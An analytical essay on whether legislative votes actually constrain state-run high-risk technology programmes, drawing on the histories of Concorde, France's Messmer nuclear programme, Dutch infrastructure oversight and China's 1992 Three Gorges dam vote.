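# Whether legislative approval gives a real check on state-run high-risk technology programmes

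## What legislative approval is, and when it counts as a check

Legislative approval is any formal act by which a legislature permits a programme, such as a resolution on a named project, a ratified treaty, a statute or a grant of money. Legislatures have voted on dams, nuclear reactors and weapons, and the question now is whether they should also vote on artificial intelligence that states run or pay for. All of these are high-risk technology programmes, meaning that their failure or misuse could do large, hard-to-reverse harm to people outside them.

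A legislature can vote on a programme without changing it. Suppose a government has chosen the size and site of a reactor. Parliament debates the plan and passes it by a wide margin, and the government builds the reactor as planned. In a neighbouring country, members refuse to vote until the government publishes its safety analysis. The analysis has a gap, and the reactor opens two years late with a different cooling system. Both parliaments approved a reactor, but only the second affected what its government built.

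### The forms of approval

The five common forms of legislative vote differ in what members can refuse and what they can change, though national rules vary.

| Form | What members vote on | What they can refuse | What they can usually alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project resolution | One named project | The project | Often nothing: the choice is yes or no |
| Treaty ratification | An agreement the executive has already signed | The country's entry into it | Rarely the text; some legislatures attach reservations |
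| Authorising statute | A law that creates or permits the programme | The programme's legal basis | The text, including limits, reporting duties and an expiry date |
| Appropriation | A law that lets the executive spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period | Some or all of the money | The sum and the conditions on its use, where budget rules allow |
| Listing in a national plan | A plan covering several years, with the project as one entry | The plan as a whole | Seldom a single entry |

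Legislatures often approve project resolutions (such as Finland's votes on reactors and China's 1992 vote on the Three Gorges dam) and plan listings much as they approve treaties. The executive has already made its decision, and members can either accept it or take the blame for wrecking it. This kind of approval is usually called ratification. Members have far more control over an authorising statute, because they can rewrite it clause by clause and make their consent depend on conditions (limits, reports or further approvals).

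Appropriations run out, so an executive that needs money every year must return to the legislature every year, whatever the legislature first thought of the programme. The constitution is a poor guide to how much members can do at that point. A parliament may have the right to reject the whole budget but no practical way to change a single line of it. Lienert (2005), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, compared the budget powers of legislatures in 28 countries and found no strong linear link between those powers and the legislature's separation from the executive. Electoral systems, second chambers, legal limits, agreements between parties and tradition all affect those powers.

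### What makes an approval a check

Legislative approval counts as a check when the legislature changes whether, when or how a programme runs, compared with what the executive would have done alone. A close vote or an angry debate is not a check if the executive then does what it would have done anyway. The change does not have to make the programme better or safer. Members who force a government to build faster, or to put the plant in a marginal constituency, have also acted as a check under this definition.

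Legislatures produce such effects in five ways. *Rejection* stops the programme outright. *Amendment* lets it proceed on other terms. In a case close to the present subject, described by Russell, Gover and colleagues in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, the British government dropped compulsion from a national identity card scheme after pressure from opposition parties and unease among its own members. *Delay* takes up the executive's time, and the executive may make concessions to avoid it. The House of Lords, the UK's upper chamber, has no final veto, yet governments settle most disputes with it by negotiation and override it only as a last resort. An *anticipated reaction* is a change the executive makes before the vote because it expects resistance. *Later stoppage* occurs when members end or suspend a programme that they or their predecessors approved, usually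 by refusing it more money.

Legitimation differs from all five because the vote adds authority to a decision without changing it. Governments value that authority even when they are sure to win the vote. Blondel (2006), in *Evaluando el poder efectivo de los Congresos*, an essay on assessing the real power of legislatures, observes that dictators tend to set up legislatures they wholly control when they could abolish them, and he takes this as evidence that a modern regime cannot look legitimate without one. A government that wants to build a doubtful dam has a similar motive. After the vote, it can answer critics by pointing to the approval of the people's representatives, and the members who voted yes have their own reason not to reopen the matter.

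A vote can lend authority to a programme that members have also altered. A legislature that legitimises a programme may therefore still have checked it, but the absence of any alteration would count as evidence that it did not.

In an executive-dominated legislature, approval is likely to legitimise a programme without checking it. A legislature is executive-dominated when its members cannot defeat the executive's proposal without consequences they are unwilling to accept. Party control, voting discipline or command of the agenda can each cause this. The Parliament of Australia's *Passing laws* describes a legislature under a tightly disciplined governing party as a "rubber-stamp". Lijphart (2012) treats executive dominance as a matter of degree. He contrasts majoritarian democracy, in which the executive dominates, with consensus democracy, in which the balance is more even, and finds a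 range of real patterns in between.

### Why counting defeats misleads

Nearly all legislatures are weak if their power is measured by how often they reject proposals. *What is a legislature in the Twenty-first century?* (Fasone, 2019) cites a rule of thumb from the political scientists David Olson and Philip Norton that in most cases the executive initiates 90 per cent of legislative business and gets 90 per cent of what it wants. If that is roughly right, the passage of a reactor bill is almost no evidence that the legislature acted as a check, since almost everything passes.

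There are at least three possible reasons why a legislature rarely defeats the executive's proposals. The legislature may be unable to refuse them. The executive may have dropped or softened the proposals that would have lost. Or the two may agree, which is common where the parliamentary majority chose the government. Of these, only the second would mean that the legislature had checked the executive without the votes showing it.

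Carl Friedrich, in *Constitutional Government and Democracy*, named the mechanism the rule of anticipated reactions. People who depend on others' consent anticipate what those others will tolerate and act accordingly, so influence can be greatest when nobody visibly exercises it. In Britain, for example, Russell and colleagues report that since the late 1990s departments have had to write a "handling strategy" before introducing a bill, listing where parliament may give trouble and how ministers will respond. A cabinet committee has to approve the strategy. This preparation suggests that parliament has influence even before a bill is introduced.

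The same researchers show that a crude count of successful amendments can wrongly suggest that the executive has complete control. They followed all 4,361 amendments proposed to 12 British government bills from 2005 to 2012. Ministers proposed 886, and parliament agreed to 95 per cent of them. Everyone else proposed 3,475, of which parliament agreed to 125 but later overturned 99, leaving a success rate below 1 per cent.

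Most of the ministers' amendments (69 per cent) had little policy substance, but 60 per cent of the substantive ones followed pressure from other members. Typically, a member proposes a change, a minister promises to consider it, the member withdraws it, and the minister introduces a similar government amendment weeks later. To trace this process, Russell and colleagues grouped amendments with similar effect into 2,050 "strands" running through the successive stages of each bill. Of the 476 strands that contributed to a change of policy, 294 began with somebody other than a minister.

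Counting failed amendments also misleads in the opposite direction, because many sponsors never meant their amendments to pass. Opposition members told the researchers that they proposed amendments to make a minister explain a clause, to advertise their own party's policy, to embarrass the government or to shift the timetable.

Even so, a quiet legislature may have little power. Much of the influence in the British data depended on members the government could not control. Of 139 successful strands that began with the opposition front bench, only 20 took place entirely in the Commons and without help from government backbenchers, the members of the governing party who hold no office. Most of the others involved the Lords, where no party had a majority. Friedrich's rule predicts no concessions from an executive that knows it will win whatever it proposes.

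Claims of invisible influence are also easy to make and hard to refute. Russell and Cowley (2015), in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, are right that critics have concentrated on visible influence and missed the bargaining behind it. But the people best placed to confirm such influence have an interest in the answer, because members like to think they mattered and ministers like to think they listened. The 120 or so interviews behind the amendment study are open to that doubt, though the tracing of amendments gives them some support. For any particular programme, a claim of anticipated reaction should rest on more than the absence of open conflict. It needs evidence such as an earlier draft that differs from the final one, a memorandum that gives parliament as the reason for the change, or a comparable programme that needed no vote and went ahead on harsher terms.

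Anticipation can also push a government to act. According to Russell and colleagues, Britain got its corporate manslaughter law because reluctant ministers gave in to years of pressure from Labour backbenchers and trade unions. An LSE article notes that backbenchers kept up the pressure with motions and private members' bills (bills introduced by members who are not ministers), which observers often dismiss as unimportant. The final vote would not have shown this pressure, because the government was passing its own bill.

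### Ways of grading a legislature

Blondel proposed in 1970 to look beyond the result of a vote to the resistance a bill meets on the way, which he called viscosity. Bills pass quickly through a compliant legislature, while a freer one slows them with long debates, many speakers and many amendments. For example, two parliaments might each pass a nuclear safety bill without a single defeat for the government, one in an afternoon and the other after nine months in committee and forty changes of wording. A count of government defeats would miss this difference in viscosity.

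It still measures friction, which does not necessarily change anything. In the British study, one opposition tactic was to table amendments to use up the committee's time. Blondel himself warned in his later essay that amendments to the executive's bills show little more than whether a legislature is wholly passive. He also thought the number of bills that members originate was a poor index, because many are small in scope and an executive may let them through to keep members away from larger questions.

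Michael Mezey's 1979 classification, which Fasone summarises, grades whole legislatures by their power over policy (strong, modest or little) and their support in the country. An *active* legislature has strong powers and solid support, and the United States Congress is the standard example. Most Western parliaments are *reactive*, meaning they respond to the executive's proposals and can modify them. A *vulnerable* legislature has strong powers but too little support to be sure of keeping them, while a *marginal* one has modest powers and weak support. *Minimal* legislatures have little or no power over policy, and Fasone places many assemblies in autocratic regimes in this category.

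These labels help in forming a first expectation, but they are less useful for judging a single programme, because the same legislature can vote independently on one question and follow the government on the next. Britain's parliament is reactive by most accounts. Yet when the Labour government proposed a ban on smoking in public places with certain exemptions, a Commons committee called for a complete ban, the government conceded a vote without party instructions, and members passed the complete ban overwhelmingly. This happened without any change to the constitution. Blondel's essay argues that constitutional provisions are too abstract to settle who has influence over whom, and that one has to look at how the executive and the legislature deal with each other in practice.

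### Why a reactor is harder to oversee than a road

Most research on legislatures concerns ordinary laws and budgets. High-risk technology creates further difficulties for legislatures, the most familiar of which is members' lack of expert knowledge. Blondel traces this lack to a change in what legislatures do. Assemblies once dealt mainly with civil, commercial and criminal law, where an educated member could follow the argument. From the late nineteenth century they also had to decide on costly public services that required technical preparation, and most members were amateurs in these subjects, without staff to help them. Blondel was writing about economic and social policy. Reactor physics is much further from members' experience than schools and hospitals are, and a layperson can spot defects in a road more easily than in a reactor.

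Blondel also worries about the remedy, because members who respond separately to voters and lobbies may alter a complex proposal so much that its parts no longer fit together. This is a serious objection to amending plans for a technical system from the floor. For example, a parliament that cuts the budget for a dam's spillway exercises a check but makes the dam more dangerous. Blondel concludes that parliaments need specialist members and staff. The problem may also be a reason to set conditions on a programme's results rather than change its design.

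Secrecy can keep most legislators from knowing what they are approving. They can inspect the plans for a road, but for a weapon they may vote on a single budget figure when the law bars most of them from knowing what it pays for. The executive then controls both the proposal and the evidence against it.

Oversight usually relies on feedback, such as the complaints that a bad road produces within weeks. Programmes whose harms are rare but large provide little of it. In an invented case, a country runs ten reactors over a four-year parliament. If the chance of a severe accident is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, the chance of four years without one is 99.6 per cent. If the reactors are ten times as dangerous, it is still 96 per cent. Members who judge the programme by its record will probably see no severe accident in either case, and they will have left office before the record is long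 enough to reveal much about the risk.

The effects of high-risk technology programmes can also be irreversible. A government that abandons a half-built road loses money, but closing a dam project does not restore a flooded valley, and cancelling a weapon does not make its designers forget how it works. The power to stop a programme later is therefore a weaker check here than elsewhere, and more depends on the early vote, which members must cast when they know least about the technology.

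### The tests

These difficulties arise at different stages of a programme, and a legislature may do well at one stage and badly at another. Five questions, asked in the order they usually come up, help in judging whether an approval constrained a programme.

1. **Was the decision still open?** By the time of the vote, contracts, treaty duties or money already spent may have made refusal too costly to contemplate. This is lock-in, and it can defeat a legislature with full legal powers.
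2. **Could members refuse?** The right to vote no is the least of it. What matters is the price of using it, which may be a lost career, a fallen government or, in some regimes, worse.
3. **What did they know?** Members need the risks, costs and alternatives in a form they can follow, and some source for them besides the executive that wants the programme.
4. **Did they control continued money?** A single approval gives members one chance, on the least information they will ever have. An appropriation that expires gives them others, provided that the executive has no other funds to draw on.
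5. **Could they set limits and enforce them?** A condition binds only if somebody outside the programme can find out that the executive has broken it, and if something the executive dislikes then follows.

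## Whether the decision was still open when the legislature voted

In January 1963 the British government presented Parliament with a treaty that committed Britain and France to build a supersonic airliner together. The treaty had already been in force for more than a month. Members could still criticise it, but refusing it would have meant breaking an international agreement. To judge whether a legislature voted in time, we have to compare the date of the vote with the date when the government actually became committed, which governments seldom announce.

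### Dating the real commitment

Researchers met this problem when they tried to measure cost overruns in transport projects. *Cost Overruns in Large-scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes the "formal decision to build", which it places at the initial funding, from the "real decision to build", which comes earlier in some projects, when the parties commit themselves. It calls this early commitment lock-in at the decision-making level. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2013) uses the term only for commitment to an ineffective course of action, but a legislature can be locked in just as firmly to a good project.

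A practical way to date the commitment is to list every step in the programme's history (studies, contracts, agreements, announcements, payments) and ask what would have been lost by stopping the next day. The programme was committed at the first step after which the people in charge would no longer have accepted that loss.

An invented example shows how early spending can settle the decision. Suppose a dam will cost 100 and be worth 70. Before work starts, a parliament should refuse it, because it would lose 30. Once the government has spent 40, only 60 remains to be paid for something worth 70. Members who weigh only future costs and benefits should then approve the dam, even though it should never have been begun, and they can do so without committing the sunk-cost fallacy (counting money that is gone whatever they do). If breaking the contracts also carries a penalty of 25, finishing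 the dam loses less than stopping it as soon as the government has spent more than 5.

Each of the common mechanisms of lock-in changes one of these figures. Early contracts and treaty duties raise the penalty for stopping. A low first estimate hides the total cost until the government has spent much of it. Splitting a programme into small steps lets spending build up before anyone votes on the whole. A study leads to a design and then a prototype, and each new sum looks modest compared with the one before. Small steps can also protect a legislature, but only if members can stop at each one without a penalty. This condition also matters for the staged approval of AI programmes.

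### Concorde

In *Concorde*, Owen (2002) reconstructs the airliner's history from British cabinet papers and a 1998 seminar at which former ministers, officials and engineers compared memories. His account lets us date the commitment to within about ten days.

| Date | Step | What stopping would then have required |
|---|---|---|
| September 1959 | The cabinet agrees to pay for first design studies | Ending the studies |
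| July 1962 | A draft agreement with France covers further feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000 | Giving up a small sum |
| 20 November 1962 | The cabinet gives the go-ahead | Reversing a cabinet decision and disappointing France |
| 29 November 1962 | Ministers sign a treaty to develop and produce the aircraft | French consent, or a breach of the treaty |
| January 1963 | Parliament receives the text | The same |

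The treaty approved agreements the firms had already made, one between the two airframe manufacturers in October 1962 and one between the engine manufacturers in November 1961.

The cabinet had plenty of warning. The estimated development cost was £150–170 million, a Treasury minister did not think the aircraft commercially viable, and neither the manufacturers nor the state airline would put in their own money. Peter Baldwin, an official in the cabinet secretariat at the time, recalled that the chairman of the committee on the project predicted his colleagues would approve it and regret it. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then said that he would not let de Gaulle do it alone, and that decided the matter.

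The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) divides the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally between Britain and France. It took effect on signature, and none of its seven articles allows either country to withdraw.

The omission seems to have been deliberate, though the evidence is people's memories from 36 years earlier. Christopher Benjamin, then a ministry official, once asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, about the missing clause. Thorneycroft replied that one could not start something so big with the French on the assumption of stopping. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, remembered hearing that colleagues had called the omission extraordinary and learned that ministers wanted it because the French would usually back out. If Denza's version is right,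 British ministers left the clause out to stop France from withdrawing, and the omission also bound their own successors.

Labour won the election of October 1964 and within ten days announced that it wished to re-examine the project urgently, though it actually wanted to cancel it. Roy Jenkins, the new minister of aviation, was outside the cabinet and had no part in the decision, but he had to present it in Paris. According to the abstract of *A Treaty too Far?*, a study of the episode, ministers realised that the agreement was a full international treaty and not a commercial one only when they considered the consequences. The government's law officers advised that France would win a case at the international court in The Hague and might receive about £200 million in damages.

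Parliament had little to do with the outcome. The Commons debated Concorde before a packed house in November but did not vote. Two weeks later a member asked what indemnities Britain would owe if it withdrew. According to Hansard (1964), the official record of debates, Jenkins replied that the agreement provided for none. His answer was accurate but could easily have misled members, because the lack of an indemnity clause left Britain open to a claim for all of France's losses. Asked for the wider cost of cancellation, he said he could not give detailed information.

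On 20 January 1965 Jenkins announced that Britain would stand by the treaty. He told members that the government still had doubts about the economics, that costs had risen to more than 200 per cent of the original estimate, and that Britain's share would be at least £140 million (Hansard, 1965). The low estimate and high penalty made building the aircraft look prudent, since on those figures it was cheaper than paying the damages. Owen puts the eventual cost to the British taxpayer at about £880 million, part of it due to inflation and devaluation.

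The penalty may also have been less certain than ministers believed. Jenkins later heard hints, which he could not verify, that the French note of January 1965 was France's last attempt and that the French would have accepted cancellation if Britain had held firm. But Handel Davies, who dealt with French officials at the time, was sure they meant to go to court. The threat kept Britain from cancelling, whether or not France would have carried it out.

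In the first months of 1965, the same government cancelled three British military aircraft, none of which was covered by a treaty. One of them, the TSR2 bomber, was much further advanced than Concorde. The comparison suggests that the treaty mattered a great deal, though Jenkins also thought that cancelling all four aircraft within six months would do the industry too much harm.

Ministers kept looking for a way to withdraw for ten years. In March 1969, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), the attorney general still saw a "fifty-fifty chance" of "unacceptable costs" if Britain withdrew alone, and the minister responsible also reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people worked on the project, half of them in Bristol. Hansard's *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement* records that when one member asked the government to seek a three-month notice clause, the full answer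 was "No". In 1973 the Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the basic fault was committing to a highly speculative project in a single stage, without break points at which either government could withdraw. The Commons could legally have refused the money in any of these years, but that would have put Britain in breach of the treaty, just as a cabinet decision to withdraw would have.

### The Messmer plan

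France committed itself to a fleet of nuclear reactors without a treaty or a vote. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the crash programme on 6 March 1974, after the oil crisis, according to a 1975 press report, *Plea for Moratorium: French Atomic Power Plan Produces Much Opposition*. By the time of the report, the mayor of Flamanville, a proposed site, was preparing to consult the inhabitants, though the local prefect had forbidden him to use the word "referendum".

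The French parliament voted on the country's earlier atomic plans in 1952 and 1957. Turpin (1983), in *Le rôle de l'État dans l'élaboration des choix énergétiques*, attributes the end of this practice to the 1958 constitution, which limited legislation to a list of subjects that did not include energy. In November 1974 the National Assembly's finance committee unanimously approved the principle of a large nuclear programme with the necessary guarantees, but noted that nobody had consulted Parliament beforehand.

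Members of parliament had many chances to speak on energy. The state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), filled more than fifty pages with references to parliamentary work on the subject between 1974 and 1977. Both chambers debated energy in May 1975, and members voted each year on the industry ministry's budget. Yet they did not vote on energy policy as a whole until October 1981. The opposition called the debates a sham but never introduced a motion of censure, which would have forced a vote.

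The budget was a weak substitute because EDF bore so much of the cost. In 1974, a rapporteur in the Sénat, the upper house, warned that the company could not raise the capital for the faster programme by its usual methods. He asked for a law that would let Parliament control how public companies set up subsidiaries and finance them with public money.

Construction had been under way for years when the new Socialist government won the vote on energy policy by 331 to 67. Parts of the programme were still open, but the government decided them itself. It had halted work on five sites that July and later gave up one of them. An earlier vote might not have stopped the programme either, given the finance committee's unanimous support in 1974, but it could have given members some means of securing the guarantees they asked for.

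### Why first estimates are too low

A legislature can vote early and still lose its choice if the first cost estimate is far too low. By the time members learn the real cost, the money spent and the contracts signed may rule out cancelling the project. Two Dutch railways illustrate this: the Betuweroute, a 160-kilometre freight line from Rotterdam to the German border, and HSL-Zuid, a 125-kilometre high-speed line. Rijksfinanciën's *Financieel kader ruimtelijke inpassing infrastructuur* (1997), an official Dutch study, found that their costs had already risen by 85 per cent. For other infrastructure projects, cost changes during planning ranged from a 64 per cent fall to a 96 per cent rise.

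Official overrun figures can leave out cost increases that come before the legislature votes, because researchers usually measure an overrun from the estimate at the formal decision. Suppose a rail line is priced at 100 when ministers commit themselves, at 185 when parliament votes and at 200 when the line opens. The official overrun is 8 per cent, but the cost has doubled since the real decision. A small official overrun may therefore result only from a late vote. Cantarelli found in *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transport Infrastructure Projects* that the greatest increases on Dutch projects came before construction, and that estimates were often much lower when politicians informally made up their minds.

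Bent Flyvbjerg, who worked with Cantarelli on this research, offers two main explanations for low estimates. Planners may sincerely expect things to go better than they do, or promoters may understate the cost to win approval. *Grote infrastructuurprojecten* (Van Wee, 2004), a literature review, also points to strategic behaviour by those with an interest in a project, and reports larger overruns for rail than for roads. The two explanations call for different remedies. An optimist may correct a forecast after seeing how similar projects turned out, but someone who understates the cost on purpose will do so again unless an outsider checks the figures.

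There is evidence of optimism about Concorde, and of resistance to correcting it. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked for the British manufacturer, used the history of other aircraft to predict Concorde's final weight, cost and timetable. By his own account, his predictions were within about 1 per cent of the actual weight and two years of the actual certification date. The managing director at first told him to tear the paper up, but later changed his mind. Davies admitted that enthusiasm may have clouded engineers' judgement, including his own. Neither recollection shows that anybody lied to ministers.

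One argument for low estimates comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. He argued in the 1960s that people underestimate their own ingenuity as well as the difficulties ahead, so a mistake about the difficulties can lead them to start worthwhile projects they would otherwise have avoided. His defenders can point to successes, but Concorde supports only the part about ingenuity. Engineers managed to build a transatlantic supersonic airliner, which was beyond the available technology in 1962, but they could not create a market for it, and Britain and France built only 16 production aircraft.

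The argument is weaker as a defence of the vote. If members approve a programme because they believe a false figure, they have not consented to the programme they get, however well it turns out. Where failure would harm outsiders, a bad guess about the programme's difficulty also affects many people who had no part in making that guess.

### The Dutch procedure for large projects

The Dutch House of Representatives, the Tweede Kamer, has standing rules for following such projects. It can designate a project as a "large project" when it believes it needs regular, tailored information to oversee it. Ten designated projects were running at the start of 2015, according to a report to the Tweede Kamer.

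After a project is designated, a committee of the House and the responsible minister discuss its starting points, which the minister records in a baseline report. Under draft rules in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, these starting points hold for the life of the project unless changed circumstances lead to a revision. The minister must then send a progress report at least every six months. At least once a year, an auditor judges whether the information is sound and complete, and whether the ministry has the project under control. The auditor may come from the government's own audit service or an accounting firm, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer.

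The baseline gives members a fixed record of what the government first promised, which Concorde's critics lacked. The procedure is still used for high-risk technology. The Tweede Kamer's *Regeling Grote Projecten 2025* (2026) counts 12 progress reports in 2025, five of them from the defence ministry, and covers Pallas, a planned reactor for medical isotopes.

But reporting cannot reopen a decision. *Eindevaluatie Groot Project HSL-Zuid*, the final evaluation of the high-speed line, lists more than forty progress reports over 22 years, two parliamentary inquiries and several investigations by the court of audit. One of the inquiries began in November 2003, after the government had set aside a reserve for overruns on the two railways. The House asked the Tijdelijke Commissie Infrastructuurprojecten, a temporary committee led by Labour member Adri Duivesteijn, to work out how the House could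 improve its own role in deciding on and overseeing large projects.

The committee reported in December 2004 that the governing coalition's interests had played an important part, and that the coalition agreement (the programme parties negotiate before forming a cabinet) sometimes worked like a decree. Members of the governing parties could then be committed to a railway before the House had examined it, even if the state had not signed a contract.

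The Tweede Kamer's *Onderzoek naar infrastructuurprojecten* (2005) records that, in the debate on the findings, the Green member Wijnand Duyvendak complained that the committee had not made enough of coalition politics. He thought it directly explained the conduct of the House, which in his view had been neither asleep nor weak-kneed. The disagreement matters for the remedy, because better reports are much less useful to members who already know that costs are rising and have promised their votes than to members who do not know.

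### Signs that a vote came too late

Some warning signs are visible at the time of a vote, without access to cabinet papers.

- A treaty or major contract took effect before the vote and has no exit clause, or has one without a stated price.
- Ministers cannot tell members what a refusal would cost.
- Supporters talk mainly about money already spent, jobs already created and partners who would take offence, and seldom about the remaining cost and the benefits still to come.
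- Nobody is still working on an alternative, such as a smaller version, another site or doing without.
- The estimate has risen steeply since ministers first announced the programme, but the papers for the vote give only the latest figure.
- The governing parties promised each other the programme before members saw the estimates.

An executive that wants approval has reason to exaggerate the consequences of rejection, so members should ask for the contracts and the legal advice before they accept that they have no choice. The lack of any way to withdraw is stronger evidence that the decision was no longer open than heavy spending alone, because legislatures have sometimes cancelled programmes that had already cost billions.

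## Votes in one-party legislatures: China and Vietnam

When China's legislature voted on the Three Gorges dam in April 1992, the state was not yet locked into the project. *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)* (Shi and Ji, 1994) gives a rough estimate that the state had spent at most 1 billion yuan on the dam since 1986, against an official price of 57 billion. China was therefore far freer to cancel the dam than Britain was to cancel Concorde. It is harder to determine whether members of the legislature could refuse to approve it.

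China's National People's Congress has almost 3,000 delegates and meets in full once a year. It can amend the constitution and dismiss the country's leaders, but only on paper, because it works under the leadership of the Communist Party. According to *Changhao Wei*, a Table.Briefings interview with a Yale researcher, it has never rejected anything. This is not true of all one-party legislatures, since Vietnam's National Assembly, which also sits under a ruling communist party, rejected a high-speed railway in 2010.

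### How the dam reached the congress

Chinese engineers and politicians had argued for decades over damming the Yangtze at the Three Gorges. Supporters wanted flood control, electricity and a deeper channel for shipping. Critics expected silt to clog the river, thought the cost estimate was far too low and objected that more than a million people would have to move. In 1986 members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly, spent 38 days at the site and reported that the dam would cost three times the official estimate. According to Shi and Ji, the National People's Congress then called for more study and kept the dam out of the five-year plan for 1986–90. Their account of the approval is the most detailed, though it comes from the dam's opponents.

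On 23 January 1989 Vice-Premier Yao Yilin told a committee of the advisory assembly that work on the Three Gorges dam could not begin within five years, so there was little point in debating it. Few people on the mainland heard about the speech. On 28 February a publisher launched *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a collection of articles against the dam that the journalist Dai Qing had edited in time for the spring session of the National People's Congress. In March, 272 delegates, about a tenth of the congress, petitioned to postpone the dam until the twenty-first century and develop the upper river and its tributaries first. The organisers left the petition out of the session's official collection of proposals. On 3 April Yao repeated at a press conference that the dam was postponed, and added that the congress would have to approve it if the government ever revived it.

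Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* attributes the postponement to pressure from delegates who had read the book. The dates make this doubtful, because Yao had announced the same five-year postponement before the book came out and before the session opened. He may have expected trouble in the congress, and he conceded that the opponents had good reasons. But neither statement that Shi and Ji quote gives the congress as the reason for waiting, so the postponement is weak evidence of an anticipated reaction.

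The project's officials kept preparing it anyway. After the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, criticism of the dam became dangerous. Police held Dai Qing for ten months, and the government banned her book. Premier Li Peng, the dam's main advocate, was more powerful after the crackdown. In July 1990 the State Council, China's cabinet, reopened the question at a meeting where opponents had a third of the speaking time. A new examination committee approved the feasibility study in August 1991.

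The congress's chairman, Wan Li, then told its standing committee that work on the dam should start soon. The Los Angeles Times' *China Will Tame the Yangtze* explained at the time that major proposals reached the committee only after party leaders had decided to approve them. Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam* records that the State Council agreed to the dam in principle on 17 January 1992. The party's top leaders met to discuss it a month later.

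In Shi and Ji's account, that second meeting backed the dam despite many misgivings. Song Ping said the model of silt build-up did not yet give reliable numbers. Yang Shangkun wanted more study of when to start. The party's general secretary, Jiang Zemin, said the state could go ahead only with adequate funds, and reported that provincial governors feared for their own projects. Jiang still urged everyone to end the debate.

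### What the delegates knew

The government put the Ministry of Water Resources, the dam's most eager promoter, in charge of publicity. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *China Parliament to Back Controversial Dam Project*, the ministry could review news reports about the dam and reject critical ones. Lu Qinkan, a government hydropower expert who opposed the dam, said the ministry did report other views, but "not in detail and only for show".

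Between October 1991 and March 1992, supporters took more than 20 groups, about 3,500 people in all, to see the dam site. Wang Ao, a delegate from Sichuan, complained that the congress's tour sometimes allowed only one 20-minute report for an entire county and left no time to hear from anyone but officials. Newspapers printed pages of questions and answers that the dam's development corporation had compiled. Li Rui, a former senior water official and longtime opponent of the dam, recalled in Probe International's *'No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness'* (2002) that the campaign for the dam called the congress's approval a mere formality because the party's Central Committee had already agreed.

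At the session, each delegate received several pounds of material in favour of the dam, while each delegation received one set of opposing papers to share. Some delegates brought more opposing material themselves. One from Hong Kong brought 200 copies of critical articles, and another brought 500 copies of a journal. Huang Shunxing, a delegate originally from Taiwan, photocopied pamphlets that the secretariat would not distribute, but he could not hand them out because the meeting's rules barred contact between delegates from different regions.

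The rule against talking to other delegations may have done as much damage as the lack of information, because sceptics could not find out how many others shared their doubts or bargain for a joint amendment. Huang and several colleagues filed a motion asking for new feasibility studies and a fresh proposal the following year, but the presidium, which ran the session, had not answered it by the morning of the vote. When Huang stood up to speak, somebody switched off every microphone in the hall except the chairman's, and Huang walked out.

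### The vote of 3 April 1992

The vote came three years to the day after Yao's press conference.

| Vote | Delegates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For | 1,767 | 67.1% |
| Against | 177 | 6.7% |
| Abstained | 664 | 25.2% |
| Did not vote | 25 | 0.9% |

These figures come from Our China Story. Shi and Ji give 644 abstentions, as does Probe International, which published their chapter, and that number raises the share in favour to 67.6 per cent. On either count, about a third of the delegates withheld their support, which was unheard of in the congress.

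Abstentions outnumbered votes against by nearly four to one, probably because abstaining was safer. A few months earlier, a member of one of the inspection groups had asked why people could not point out the dam's defects, and the education minister had replied that only the exiled "elites" of June 1989 opposed it. Some abstainers also cited a lack of information, including Qian Guoying, a delegate from Qinghai, who said he had to abstain because he was poorly informed.

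The general secretary normally tells party members in the congress how to vote, but according to Shi and Ji, Jiang made an unusual concession and did not. The size of the dissent may therefore reflect the missing instruction as well as the strength of feeling against the dam. The vote is not evidence that a third of the congress would have defied an order.

Zhou Lang, a delegate from Tianjin, asked why the government had brought the dam to the congress but not other major projects, such as the Daya Bay nuclear power station. Some delegates suspected that the dam's managers wanted to shift responsibility to the legislature, and Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion. If they were right, the vote was meant to give the project legitimacy, and it gave less than the government wanted.

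### What the congress approved

The resolution is only two sentences long in the English version in Probe International's *The Resolution on the Construction of the Three Gorges Project* (1994). The congress approved including the dam in the national development programme for 1991–2000 and left the State Council to carry out the project "at an appropriate time", in view of the economy and the state's resources. It also called for continued research into the problems already identified.

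The resolution is, in form, an entry in a national plan. The congress set no limit on the cost or the number of people who would have to move, fixed no height for the dam, and did not require the government to report back. Li Peng and other leaders had calmed some opponents by promising that construction would wait until the budget deficit fell. In place of that promise, the resolution left the State Council to judge its own finances and gave no figure that anyone could hold it to.

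The only change the delegates won was the clause on research, which the Chongqing delegation suggested. Chongqing lies upstream of the dam, where critics expected silt to cause floods, so its delegates had a local reason to push for the clause. But the clause does not specify who should do the research or what should happen if a problem cannot be solved. It had almost no force as a condition, though opponents could quote it. In 1993 Liu Caipin, another delegate from Taiwan, wrote to the congress's new chairman to demand that the congress study the dam as the resolution required, but that year's session did not discuss the subject.

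In May 1993, soon after the vote, an examination committee put the cost at 75.1 billion yuan before inflation and interest, about a third more than the official 1992 figure. With inflation and interest, the total was 224 billion. Shi and Ji's editors suspect that the government held back the realistic estimate until it had the congress's approval. They offer no direct proof, but the timing is consistent with the Dutch and British projects, where first estimates were also low.

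The congress also had limited financial control over the dam. EBSCO lists a special construction fund, an existing power plant at Gezhouba and the state-owned China Development Bank among the dam's funding sources. A project funded this way depends less on the annual budget that the congress votes on.

In 1991 the Los Angeles Times put the number of people living in the area to be flooded at 725,000. By 2005 more than 1.1 million people had left. Human Rights Watch obtained two confidential police reports from the early years of resettlement, which show that the authorities were planning for protests and pitched battles while assuring the public that the dam would promote stability. The Environment & Society Portal records severe damage to the region's wildlife. In May 2011 the State Council acknowledged urgent problems with resettlement, the environment and geological hazards, and approved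 a plan to deal with them.

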